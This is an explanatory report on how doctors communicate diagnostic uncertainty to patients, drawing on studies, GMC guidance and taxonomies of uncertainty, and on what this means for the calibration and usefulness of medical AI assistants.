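# How Clinicians Communicate Uncertainty, and What Medical AI Assistants Should Learn from It

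## What uncertainty means in a consultation and in a medical AI answer

Medical uncertainty means that a clinician cannot be sure what is wrong with a patient, how an illness will develop or which treatment will help. Clinicians face it daily, and researchers have used recorded consultations, staged experiments and training trials to study what doctors tell patients about it. The same problem now arises for medical AI assistants, which answer health questions from patients or clinicians. These assistants usually run on a large language model, a program that learns to write text by processing huge amounts of it.

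A patient went to a British general practice with a red shin after a fall. The GP (general practitioner, or family doctor) explained that the redness could be inflammation from the knock to the bone or an infection, and asked the patient to keep an eye on it. If the redness spread, that would point to cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the skin. Russell, Boswell and colleagues (2024) quote the GP's words in *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, a study of consultations filmed in 2017 and 2018.

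Doctors call that last part safety-netting, which means telling a patient which changes to watch for, how long to wait and where to seek help. In the quoted words, the GP names the change to watch for but doesn't say how long to wait. The GP also expresses uncertainty implicitly, by listing two possible causes. Words like "probably" are implicit too, while "I'm not sure what this is" would be explicit.

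The same patient might instead ask an AI assistant, "I fell over, my shin is red, is it infected?" The assistant has only that sentence, and perhaps a photograph, to go on. It can't press on the bone or feel whether the skin is hot. It might state flatly that this is a bruise. It might say the redness is "probably" inflammation, using a hedge, a word that weakens one particular claim. It might add a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes, but this general warning applies equally to every answer and so gives the patient no information about this leg. Or it might ask whether the red patch has grown since the morning and whether the patient has a fever. Some of the doubt here is reducible, meaning that a question, an examination, a test or waiting could remove it.

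In this report, diagnostic uncertainty means not knowing which condition explains a patient's symptoms. The review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* gives two different definitions. One, from Bhise and colleagues in 2018, is the clinician's own sense of being unable to explain the problem. The other counts any statement that directly or indirectly signals doubt to the patient. A doctor can have doubts and never voice them, or voice doubt out of habit while feeling fairly sure. The gap between stated and actual uncertainty may be wider with an AI assistant, because a language model can easily add a phrase like "I can't be certain" to any answer. The phrase is informative only if answers that contain it are wrong more often than answers that don't.

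### How common the doubt is

In general practice, a first visit often ends without a firm diagnosis. Scott, Doust and colleagues (2023), in *Coping with uncertainty in clinical practice*, cite a small British study of 50 new patients with a diagnostic problem, fewer than half of whom had a certain diagnosis by the end of the first consultation. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* reports that most symptoms in primary care resolve within three months, but that a third may never be explained.

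Estimates of how many patients stay in that position depend heavily on who is counting. The review gives a figure of "up to 35%" for patients with several unexplained or undifferentiated symptoms. *The General Practitioner's Consultation Approaches to Medically Unexplained Symptoms* (Hansen, Rosendal and colleagues, 2012) gives 10–15% for the narrower label "medically unexplained symptoms", and reports that GPs vary a great deal in which patients they give it to.

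Emergency departments have more equipment and a different job, which is to find or exclude conditions that might soon kill the patient. Scott and colleagues report that, of 592 patients who arrived at one American department acutely short of breath, almost a third remained undiagnosed after the full standard work-up. *Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training* cites an estimate that at least 37% of patients who go home from emergency departments do so with a "symptom-based diagnosis". For example, a patient who arrives with chest pain may go home with a diagnosis of chest pain after tests exclude the immediate dangers.

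Patients admitted to hospital also face diagnostic uncertainty. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* examined 850 records of acute admissions, and 430 of them listed more than one possible diagnosis. The other 420 listed only one, but in 309 of those the clinician did not indicate, in words or numbers, how sure they were. A colleague reading those 309 records later could not have told whether the diagnosis was a firm conclusion or a first guess.

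These studies measure different things (whether the doctor was certain after one visit, whether the cause was still unknown after tests, and whether a form listed several possible diagnoses), so averaging them into one rate would be a mistake. Roughly a third to a half of these encounters seem to leave the diagnosis open. An AI assistant that never expressed doubt about such cases would convey more certainty than the doctors who examined the patients had.

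### The duty to tell the patient

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Its guidance *Decision making and consent* (2020, updated in December 2024) covers uncertainty about diagnosis. The information that doctors must give patients will usually include uncertainties about the diagnosis or prognosis, along with options for further investigation. A doctor who is uncertain about the diagnosis should explain this to the patient. A doctor who can't answer a question must explain whether they are personally unsure or the matter is inherently uncertain.

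For the patient with the red shin, that distinction decides what to do next. If this GP doesn't know but a colleague would, the patient should see the colleague. If nobody could tell on day one, a second opinion is a waste of an afternoon and the sensible course is to wait and watch. (Researchers have divided up the sources of uncertainty much more finely than this.)

Under GMC guidance, a doctor may delay sharing some information, but should then tell the patient that there is more to discuss, and must record what is outstanding and why. Doctors may withhold information a patient needs to make a decision only in very exceptional circumstances, when they believe that sharing it would cause serious harm. Serious harm means more than the patient becoming upset or refusing treatment, and the GMC advises doctors to get legal advice before withholding information for this reason. The GMC also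 accepts that listing every conceivable risk would be unreasonable, and tells doctors to fit the discussion to the patient.

The instruction that doctors must reveal doubts about a diagnosis is in the professional guidance. People often mention *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* alongside it, and the judgment did shape the guidance, as *The GMC has updated its guidance on consent* explains (it is published by the Medical Defence Union, which advises and defends doctors). But *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as concerning a doctor's duty to disclose the material risks of a given treatment and any reasonable alternatives, so it would be a stretch to cite it as a ruling on diagnostic doubt.

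Doctors do not always follow the guidance. In earlier work by Cox and colleagues, doctors given written cases did not always disclose their uncertainty about the diagnosis. Some withheld it to avoid worrying the patient, and others disclosed it for the same reason.

The GMC wrote this guidance for doctors. It does not regulate chatbots, so it can't bind the companies that make them. The guidance is still the most detailed statement available of what a person who asks a medical question is owed, and it is a reasonable starting point for an AI assistant.

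### Who uses the assistants

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare in a given week, and that over 40 million do so every day. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) gives a slightly higher weekly figure from the company, more than 230 million people. In the United States, seven in ten healthcare conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours.

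Survey estimates of how many Americans use AI for health information differ. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. OpenAI cites its own survey, in which three in five adults had used AI tools for health or healthcare in the past three months. "AI tools" is a broader category than chatbots, which may explain part of the gap, and OpenAI has more to gain from a high figure than KFF does. Use is rising, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the largest increases among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

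Most people in the KFF poll who had turned to AI wanted immediate advice, and some, especially younger adults, turned to it partly because care was expensive or hard to get. In the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) adds that some users want to diagnose themselves and others want to understand a lab result. Nearly all of these users find the information helpful, but that is weak evidence that it was right, since someone who could reliably spot a wrong answer would have had less need to ask.

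Clinicians use AI assistants too. In an American Medical Association survey that OpenAI cites, two-thirds of American physicians said they used AI for at least one task in 2024, up from 38% the year before, but only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis. Those numbers are two years old and probably too low now.

Patients using a tool such as ChatGPT Health and clinicians using one such as OpenEvidence, which returns concise answers with citations, may ask the same medical question but need different answers. The clinician has examined the patient, can order a blood test and can judge whether a cited trial applies, so "cellulitis cannot be excluded" is useful to them. A patient with a sore leg who is deciding whether to go out tonight needs to know the signs that an infection is spreading and when to seek care.

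### How accurate the best systems are, and what needless doubt costs

The strongest recent result comes from Microsoft, which announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO on October 22, 2026, in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the test, which turns 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, hard by design, into encounters that unfold in steps. The diagnostician, human or machine, decides which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to commit to an answer. MAI-DxO does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts. It revises its working hypotheses as results come in, whereas existing medical models typically take in all the findings at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*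 (2026) explains.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The 2025 version reported a fourfold lead over experienced physicians, which roughly matches the comparison with physicians who had no references. Against physicians who could look things up, as they do at work, the lead is a little over twofold.

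That is still a very large lead. However, the physicians worked alone, without a specialist team to consult, and the cases were simulations, so the study can't show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The system could also request any test in a case file, which gives it much more information than a chatbot has from one sentence about a shin.

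When an assistant is this accurate, indiscriminate hedging can lead to many more wrong diagnoses. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that in each hard case a physician either adopts the assistant's answer, which is right 83% of the time, or falls back on their own judgment, which is right 36% of the time. If the physician always adopts the answer, 83 of 100 diagnoses are right. If the assistant hedges every answer equally, and the physician therefore discards half of them at random, the expected number falls to 59.5 (half of 83 plus half of 36), a loss of more than 23 correct diagnoses. With an assistant that was right only 40% of the time, the loss would be two.

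If the assistant instead flagged exactly the 17 answers it got wrong, and the physician did as well on those cases as on the rest, the total would rise to about 89 correct diagnoses. That figure is probably too high, since cases the assistant gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too. The better the assistant, the more correct diagnoses are lost by discouraging people from using it, and the more important it is that it expresses doubt about the answers that are actually wrong. This count ignores how serious each error is, so a missed infection counts the same as a wasted trip to the clinic.

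### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Take 100 answers that an assistant gives at 80% confidence. If it is well calibrated, 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right the assistant is overconfident, and if 95 are right it is underconfident. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

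Calibration can only be judged over many answers. A single answer of "80% sure it's inflammation" can't be shown to be well or poorly calibrated, because the patient's shin is either infected or it isn't.

An assistant can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the reader decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant is right 83 times in 100 and attaches "83% confident" to every answer. The reader can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A second assistant is also right 83 times in 100, but it marks 80 of its answers as 95% certain, of which 76 are right, and the other 20 as 35% certain, of which 7 are right. It is just as accurate and well calibrated, and the reader can see which 20 answers most need checking. A good assistant therefore needs confidence levels that vary between answers and match how often those answers are right.

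### Reliance, trust and the quality of a decision

Good calibration achieves little if people ignore it. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as when the assistant says an infected shin is bruised and the patient goes to bed reassured. Underreliance means rejecting right advice, as when the assistant correctly urges a visit to urgent care and the patient decides that chatbots always say that. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Anything that makes people more suspicious of all advice, such as a large red disclaimer, will tend to reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, so a study that measured only overreliance would count it as a success. Experiments therefore have to report both kinds of error.

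Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Cox and colleagues showed filmed consultations to 111 members of the public and had them rate their trust in the doctor from 0 to 10. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what a person does with the advice. Trust and reliance can easily differ. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still follow one's advice late in the evening when no other help is available, and someone who trusts their GP may never get round to going back. Cox and colleagues also asked viewers how likely they would be to seek further help if symptoms persisted, but this measures intention, which is closer to behaviour than trust is but still not behaviour.

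The quality of the decision is separate from both. A patient who rightly rejects the assistant's claim that the shin is only bruised shows appropriate reliance, but still makes a poor choice if they then take a friend's leftover antibiotics. A good outcome doesn't prove that the choice was good either, since someone who does nothing while the redness climbs towards the knee for four days may still recover by luck.

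## How medical uncertainty has been classified

The GMC's distinction between a doctor's own ignorance and inherent uncertainty leaves out a good deal. A patient waiting for a blood result needs quite different help from one who has every result but can't decide whether a few more months of life are worth the chemotherapy, though both would call themselves uncertain.

Most of the recent attempts to classify medical uncertainty start from the taxonomy in *Varieties of uncertainty in health care*, a 2011 paper by Paul Han, William Klein and Neeraj Arora. The paper defines uncertainty as a person's conscious awareness of not knowing something. By that definition, a doctor who is wrong but sure isn't uncertain, which will matter when the answer comes from an AI assistant. The taxonomy classifies uncertainty by its source (where it comes from), its issue (what it is about) and its locus (who has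 it).

### Where a doubt comes from

The taxonomy lists three sources of uncertainty. One is probability, where the outcome is a matter of chance even when doctors know the risk. Han, Babrow and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in health care*, give the example of a treatment with a 20% chance of helping. Even if that figure is exactly right, nobody can tell a particular patient whether the treatment will work.

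Ambiguity means the risk itself is poorly known because evidence is missing, weak or conflicting. The same treatment might have a 10–30% chance of helping, perhaps because the only trial was small. Complexity means there are too many interacting causes or pieces of information to interpret with confidence. For example, an 80-year-old with heart failure, failing kidneys and nine daily medicines starts to feel dizzy. Her doctor can look up the side effects of each medicine and still not know which combination is causing it.

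Statisticians draw a similar distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge. Han and colleagues classify probability as aleatory, and ambiguity and complexity as epistemic. These classifications depend on current knowledge, and uncertainty that seems irreducible can later prove reducible. Frost (2026), in *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties*, gives the example of allopurinol, a gout drug that causes a severe reaction in a few patients. Doctors once thought the reaction was unpredictable, but they now know that people with a particular gene variant have a nearly 100-fold higher risk, so part of the uncertainty was epistemic.

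Of the sources of uncertainty, complexity has the least settled definition. Han and colleagues describe it as features of risk information that make it hard to understand. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents*, a study of medical residents, instead describes it as risk that depends on a large set of often unknown factors. A clearer explanation may remove the difficulty if it lies in the information, but not if the factors are unknown. In that case, it is also hard to say how complexity differs from ambiguity.

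### What a doubt is about, and who has it

The issues fall into three groups: scientific, practical and personal. A woman who has found a lump in her breast could face all three. Her scientific doubts may concern diagnosis (is it cancer?), prognosis (will it come back?), cause (did hormone treatment bring it on?) or treatment (would adding chemotherapy to surgery help?).

Practical doubts concern the structures of care, such as whether the local surgeon is good at this operation, and its processes, such as how the patient can get an earlier scan. Personal doubts may be psychosocial, such as how her partner and employer will take the news, or existential, such as what purpose her life has if it turns out to be short.

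Han and colleagues treat source and issue as independent, so any of the three sources can combine with any of the eight kinds of issue. This gives 24 possible kinds of uncertainty, without distinguishing who is uncertain.

The locus is the person who is uncertain. The surgeon may know that the evidence for chemotherapy is weak while the patient believes it is strong. Han and colleagues say that gaps like this often arise because physicians are reluctant to disclose scientific uncertainty. The patient, in turn, may know that she would rather lose the breast than worry about it, but the surgeon won't know that until somebody asks her. Relatives, other clinicians and policymakers can also be uncertain.

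### What other schemes add

The oldest scheme is the closest to the GMC's. It comes from the sociologist Renée Fox, who observed students at Cornell's medical college from 1953 to 1958. *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (Fox, 1980) recounts the three kinds of uncertainty they met. The first came from not having mastered existing medical knowledge, and the second from the limits of that knowledge. The third was the difficulty of telling the first two apart or, as one student put it, of knowing whether it was "your fault" or "the fault of the field".

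That last kind of uncertainty is easy to underrate. In 2020 researchers described VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease caused by mutations in a single gene. Frost notes that many patients with it had previously met the criteria for other diseases. A doctor puzzled by such a patient in 2015 might reasonably have suspected a gap in their own reading, but would have been wrong, because the syndrome had not yet been described. In the 2011 taxonomy, a gap in the doctor's reading and a gap in medical knowledge would both count as ambiguity, and the locus only partly separates them.

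Fox also came to doubt how widely these categories apply. While doing research in Zaire in the 1960s, Fox encountered ways of explaining illness, mainly through supernatural, psychic and interpersonal forces, that left no room for chance. A patient who explains illness this way may not feel that "20%" answers their question.

Beresford's *Uncertainty and the Shaping of Medical Decisions* (1991) drew on interviews with Canadian physicians and distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty comes from inadequate scientific data, and personal uncertainty from not knowing the patient's wishes. Conceptual uncertainty, which has no obvious place in the 2011 taxonomy, comes from applying abstract criteria to a concrete case. For example, if intensive care is limited to patients with "a reasonable prospect of recovery", two doctors who agree on every fact about a patient can still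 disagree about whether the patient qualifies.

Critics have pointed out that Beresford's categories, unlike those of Han, Klein and Arora, came from data. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* draws the same contrast. The point is fair but not decisive, because Beresford's categories describe uncertainty that affects how doctors allocate medical resources, and a study of another kind of decision might have produced a different list.

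Greenhalgh (2013) drew four categories of uncertainty from visits with four of her own primary care patients. Two of them, doubt about the research evidence and doubt about what is best for this particular patient, overlap with the schemes already described. Greenhalgh adds doubt about the patient's story, meaning how to explore the context of a life that the doctor sees only in short visits. The fourth category covers risks that arise when several people and machines share the care. It fits chatbots rather well, although Greenhalgh was writing long before patients could describe their symptoms to one.

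#### Doubt that changes with time

Han and colleagues accept that their 2011 taxonomy shows uncertainty as static and all-or-nothing. The nursing theorist Merle Mishel had already looked at what happens to patients over time. Nursology's *Mishel’s Uncertainty in Illness Theory and Reconceptualized Uncertainty in Illness Theory* compares two versions of her theory. In the original, a patient who copes well returns to their previous level of functioning. The later version covers chronic or potentially recurring illness, where the uncertainty never goes away and the hoped-for outcome is a new set of values.

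How a patient gets from dread to that new outlook is less clear. Eppel-Meichlinger, Kobleder and Mayer (2024), in *Refining Mishel's Reconceptualized Uncertainty in Illness Theory*, object that Mishel's account is too abstract to explain this change. *From existential uncertainty to a new mindset promoting recovery* followed women with vulvar neoplasia (abnormal growths, some of them cancerous) and found that different types of uncertainty arose at different points in the illness. Existential doubt turned positive only once the women could cope with it. Some of the interviews were short and the condition is unusual, so the pattern may not hold for other illnesses.

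*Temporal uncertainty in disease diagnosis* (Hofmann, 2023) sorts diagnostic uncertainty by whether it concerns the past, present or future. Patients can misremember their past or not know which parts of it matter, and tests in the present can be wrong. Uncertainty about the future is of two kinds. Progression uncertainty concerns how a diagnosed disease will unfold, and development uncertainty concerns whether something a test has detected will ever cause symptoms. Better technology reduces some of these uncertainties but increases development uncertainty, because it produces more and earlier findings of unknown significance.

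#### How many categories are enough

In *A revised model of uncertainty in complex healthcare settings*, Pomare, Churruca and colleagues (2019) tried to sort 94 studies of healthcare professionals by the issues in the 2011 taxonomy, but some did not fit. Their revised model adds uncertainty about systems and ethics, according to *Navigating the uncertainty*, a study of vaccine hesitancy. The revised model also treats the types of uncertainty as overlapping, whereas the older taxonomy seemed to keep them separate.

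In *Developing an integrated multilevel model of uncertainty in health care*, Eachempati, Büchter and colleagues (2022) reviewed 33 publications and built a model with 11 themes, from personal to global, on three levels that affect one another. They had not tested the model in a real setting, and most of the research behind it came from North America and Europe.

The criticism that doubts overlap is right, but adding categories is a poor remedy. Eleven overlapping themes describe more than three sources do, but they are less useful for sorting doubts into kinds. They may suit a government deciding whether to put fluoride in the water, one of the examples Eachempati and colleagues work through. For a doctor with one patient and ten minutes, the older taxonomy is easier to use, so long as the doctor also asks Fox's question about whose ignorance it is. Han and colleagues say that users should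 expand or shrink their taxonomy to suit the problem, and that its broader value is still unproven.

### One headache, six doubts

Suppose a 45-year-old teacher gets the worst headache of her life while climbing the stairs. The pain peaks within a minute. She goes to hospital, where a CT scan of her head is normal.

The doctor's main fear is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, usually from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). CT finds most of these bleeds, but it becomes less reliable over the hours as the blood disperses. The doctor could truthfully say at this point, "We're not sure what caused it," and that would cover at least six separate doubts.

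| Doubt | Source and issue | Whose doubt | Reducible? | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long after the pain began was the scan? | Ambiguity; diagnosis | The doctor's | Yes, at once | A question |
| Did the scan miss a bleed? | Probability, once the timing is clear; diagnosis | Both | Almost entirely | A test, such as a lumbar puncture |
| If it wasn't a bleed, what was it? | Complexity; diagnosis and cause | Both | Often only in part | An examination, a scan of the blood vessels, waiting |
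| Will it happen again? | Probability; prognosis | Both | Not today | Waiting, with safety-netting |
| Where should she go if it returns at night? | Ambiguity; practical | The patient's | Yes | A question to the staff |
| Is the remaining risk worth a needle in the back? | No source fits well; personal | The patient's, and the doctor's until she is asked | Not by more evidence | Her own judgement of what matters |

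Asking about timing is easy, and the answer can greatly change the estimated risk of a bleed after a normal scan. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 people with headaches like this have had a bleed, and CT raises no false alarms. If an early scan finds 99 of the bleeds, then 901 people have a normal scan and one of them has a hidden bleed, a risk of about 1 in 900. If a late scan finds only 90, then 910 people have a normal scan and ten of them have a hidden bleed, a risk of 1 in 91.

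If a doctor doesn't know when the pain began, the uncertainty is ambiguity, because the doctor can only say that the risk lies somewhere between those two figures. Once the teacher says "about two hours before the scan", the range narrows to a single figure, and the remaining uncertainty is probability. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower spine and looks for traces of blood, can then resolve most of that uncertainty.

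Clinicians have other ways to reduce diagnostic doubt. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, lists referral, early follow-up, hospital admission, trying a treatment and allowing time to pass. Not all of these suit this patient. A painkiller may relieve her headache, but pain from a bleed can ease too, so relief would hardly change the risk. Waiting will eventually show whether the headache returns, but too late for the decision she has to make today.

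Tests can also add new doubts. A scan of the blood vessels might reveal a small, unruptured aneurysm, which many people have without ever knowing. The teacher would then have to wonder whether it had anything to do with the pain and whether it will ever bleed. Hofmann calls the second kind of doubt development uncertainty.

At some point the doctor has to stop looking. Frost, following the physician Jerome Kassirer, treats certainty as a threshold for action. Doctors need enough of it to choose well, and how much is enough depends on the dangers of the disease, the treatment and the next test. A missed bleed can kill, which is a reason to test even when a bleed is very unlikely, but a lumbar puncture is unpleasant and can also cause a bad headache. If the chance of a bleed is 1 in 900, one sensible patient might go home while another, who lives alone and an hour from the hospital, might ask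 for the puncture, and better evidence would not settle which of them is right.

### What changes when an AI answers

The next day, the teacher types into a medical AI assistant at home, "Had a terrible headache yesterday, scan was normal, still hurts. Is it a migraine?" All six doubts remain, and there are now some new ones.

*CURE-AI*, a framework for clinical AI systems, already adapts the clinical taxonomies to the stages of care. It separates doubt that more tests or a fuller history could reduce from doubt that comes from inherent probability, and relates both to the variability of AI outputs. Except where a source is named, the three additions below (the missing examination, the facts the user left out and the model's errors) are this report's inferences from the 2011 taxonomy and the headache case, not a published scheme.

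The most obvious, as with the red shin, is that the assistant can't examine her, so it can't check whether her neck is stiff. Doctors sometimes lack this kind of information too. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites one study in which nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination, and another in which clinical information was missing from 13.6% of American primary care consultations. But a doctor who notices the gap can usually fill it by examining the patient, while the assistant can only send her to someone who can.

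Her message also doesn't mention when the scan took place or that she takes a blood thinner, because she has had no indication that either matters. The missing information about the blood thinner is the most dangerous gap in the conversation, but it would not appear in the taxonomy's table if uncertainty is conscious awareness of not knowing. She knows that she takes the drug, and the assistant has not raised the subject, so neither is uncertain about it in that sense.

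Asking a question would close this gap, and systems such as MAI-DxO already choose their own questions. Noticing that information is missing is harder. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* suggests testing whether a model points out the problem when it is given a chest X-ray and asked to diagnose a knee injury. That is a useful minimum, but the teacher's message is a harder test because it looks complete.

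The wording of the teacher's question also matters. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee GPs in Germany told interviewers that vague questions to a language model could leave them less certain, and one worried that suggestive questions invite the answer they suggest. "Is it a migraine?" is a suggestive question, and the teacher has less training than the GPs to recognize that.

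The last addition is error in the model. The model may have learned something false or out of date, or it may fail to apply what it has learned. It can also produce different outputs when asked the same clinical question again, as *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* points out. Suppose a patient asks ten times and the assistant answers "migraine" in seven of them. That doesn't mean she has a 70% chance of having a migraine, because the variation comes from the model and her condition is the same each time. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the repetition will falsely reassure her.

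*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* classifies a model's sensitivity to rewording as aleatory uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to chance. That may suit engineers, but it would mislead a patient, who would take "chance" to refer to the illness. Fox's scheme fits better because the model's errors resemble the student's incomplete mastery of existing medical knowledge. The teacher then faces Fox's third problem, since she can't tell whether the gap is in the assistant's knowledge or in medical knowledge itself.

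According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most clinical AI systems combine uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from gaps in knowledge into one confidence score, although the two call for different actions. The paper's example is heatmaps that mark the parts of a medical image that need careful attention. The marked areas often reflect gaps in the model's training, and clinicians may mistake them for real complexity in the patient.

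"70% confident that this is a migraine" has the same defect. The remaining 30% might be there because headaches like hers sometimes turn out to be something else, in which case she needs to know what to watch for. It might be there because she hasn't said when the scan was, which she could quickly add, or because nobody has examined her since the scan, in which case she should go back. The model may also be unreliable on this subject, in which case she should ask someone else.

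## What doctors say to real patients when they are unsure

The hospital doctor who saw the teacher with the headache had several doubts and only a few minutes to talk about them. Researchers have studied situations like this by recording real visits, sending actors to doctors as patients, and asking doctors to talk through written cases. They have found that doctors voice doubt fairly often, but mostly through hints, and rarely when a patient asks whether something is seriously wrong.

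### How often doctors voice doubt

Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, audiotaped visits by 216 patients to 43 physicians at an American general medicine clinic. The physicians expressed uncertainty in 71% of the visits. According to *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review by Maria Dahm and colleagues, that figure counts only direct statements such as "I don't know" or "It's not clear", so it would not include a remark like "it's probably a virus". The uncertainty could be about treatment or prognosis as well as diagnosis, and many of the patients had long-standing illnesses.

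Studies that count something else get much lower figures. Tai-Seale, Stults and colleagues (2012), in *Expressing uncertainty in clinical interactions*, divided 385 videotaped visits by patients over 65 into topics. Physicians voiced uncertainty in about 12% of topics and patients in 20%. This doesn't have to conflict with the 71%. If a visit covers ten topics and the doctor has a 12% chance of voicing doubt on each, the chance of hearing it at least once is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or roughly 70%. (Ten is a guess, and doubts probably cluster in the same visits, so the close match is partly luck.)

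Doctors also spend very little time explaining how they arrive at a diagnosis. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study of 263 recorded consultations in which doctors spent less than 1% of the time, or under nine seconds of a 15-minute visit, sharing their thinking about the diagnosis.

Real patients ask different things, which makes it hard to compare doctors. Ronald Epstein and colleagues therefore used standardized patients, actors who present the same symptoms to every doctor. The actors visited 100 primary care doctors unannounced and secretly recorded them. In one role the actor had chest pain typical of acid reflux, and in the other the actor had vague chest pain with other unexplained symptoms. In both roles, the actor worried aloud that it might be "something serious".

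The actors expressed worry 613 times. Doctors acknowledged the worry in 40% of their replies, asked more clinical questions in 17%, offered reassurance in 10% and showed empathy in 6%, according to *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*, the American funding agency's summary of the study. The 2021 review by Cox and colleagues reports that expressions of uncertainty such as "I don't know" were the rarest reply.

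David Seaburn and colleagues sent similar actors to 23 physicians. Ten tended to acknowledge that the symptoms were ambiguous and asked what the patient thought. The other 13 tended to deny the ambiguity and offered a diagnosis earlier in the visit. In an example from Slate's *Doctors hate ambiguity* (2015), an actor described vague chest pain and the doctor said the cause was acid reflux, which was the right diagnosis for the other role.

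Physicians who did acknowledge the ambiguity nearly always added an instruction about what to do next. This seems sensible, and the GP with the red-shin patient did the same. *Physicians' responses to patients' medically unexplained symptoms*, another study from Epstein's group, found that doctors asked less about unexplained symptoms than about straightforward ones. That is more worrying, because asking is the easiest way to remove reducible uncertainty and might have helped most with the unexplained symptoms.

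### The words they use

Dahm and colleagues collected the wording doctors used to disclose uncertainty in 19 studies of primary care. Explicit disclosures were all statements with a "not" in them, while implicit ones varied much more in form.

| Form | Examples |
|---|---|
| Negated statement (explicit) | "I don't know"; "that's not a hundred percent" |
| Modal verb | "this might be"; "could be caused by" |
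| Adverb | "probably"; "maybe" |
| Verb of perception | "it looks like"; "it appears to be" |
| Opening phrase | "I think"; "my guess is" |
| Question | "If I was to say to you…?" |
| Condition | "If you feel better in a week" |
| Behaviour | hesitating before the diagnosis |

The review mistakenly concludes that doctors disclose doubt implicitly less often than explicitly. It bases this on 13 studies that described explicit disclosure and ten that described implicit disclosure, but the number of studies describing each kind doesn't show how often doctors use it. Gordon and colleagues suspected that implicit expressions were the most common kind, but found them too hard to code.

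How doctors phrase a possible diagnosis affects how much patients say in reply, which matters because a quiet patient may be holding back a fact that would settle the diagnosis. Patients often said little or nothing when doctors simply named a possible diagnosis, but were more willing to give their own view when doctors phrased it as a question. Patients also replied less to doctors who looked away while giving the diagnosis.

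It is also unclear whether patients recognise implicit expressions of uncertainty, such as "probably". One Dutch study in the review found no relationship between doctors' implicit uncertainty and the anxiety of 82 patients. This may be because such wording doesn't make patients anxious or because these patients didn't notice it.

### One headache, 36 explanations

In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 British hospital doctors four written cases and asked them to tell an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient. The doctors did not know that the study was about uncertainty. They all had the same facts, so any differences in what they disclosed came from the doctors themselves.

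In one case, which closely resembled the teacher's, a 30-year-old man with a severe headache had a CT scan within three hours, and it was normal. Only a quarter of the doctors acknowledged having no clear explanation for the headache, and 28% suggested a harmless cause such as migraine. Although 39% mentioned how good CT is at detecting a bleed, only one doctor said outright that it isn't 100% reliable. Most told him to come back if he got worse, but only one explained that this was in case they had missed something.

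In another case, a 75-year-old woman had mild anaemia and the doctor was ordering tests, partly to look for myeloma, a blood cancer. Most doctors (83%) named a harmless possible cause, but only 42% mentioned cancer. In a third case, a man had years of bowel trouble and normal tests. Half the doctors told him, without expressing doubt, that he had irritable bowel syndrome, though no test can confirm it.

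Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. British guidance lets doctors use a CT scan within six hours to exclude a bleed, so a doctor has a reasonable case for not mentioning the tiny remaining risk. It is harder to defend sending a woman for cancer tests without telling her what they are for.

Across all four cases, doctors expressed uncertainty implicitly more often than explicitly, and the interviews suggest why. Many doctors wanted to be honest without frightening patients, and hinting seemed to allow both. One liked the phrase "something sinister" because it introduced the idea of cancer without "planting horrible thoughts". Others thought that discussing false negatives would overload patients or lead them to demand needless tests. Most had received no formal teaching on communicating uncertainty, and several recalled that medical school had emphasised certainty.

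The doctors had different aims, which could conflict. Some put reassurance first, while others wanted the patient to know enough to come back if something had been missed. Even doctors with the same aim disagreed about how to achieve it. A majority wanted to limit worry. Most thought naming an unlikely cancer would add to it, but a few thought silence was worse, because a patient who already fears cancer may go home wondering whether the doctor considered it. With an especially anxious patient, one doctor would explain more about why further tests were unnecessary, and another would explain less.

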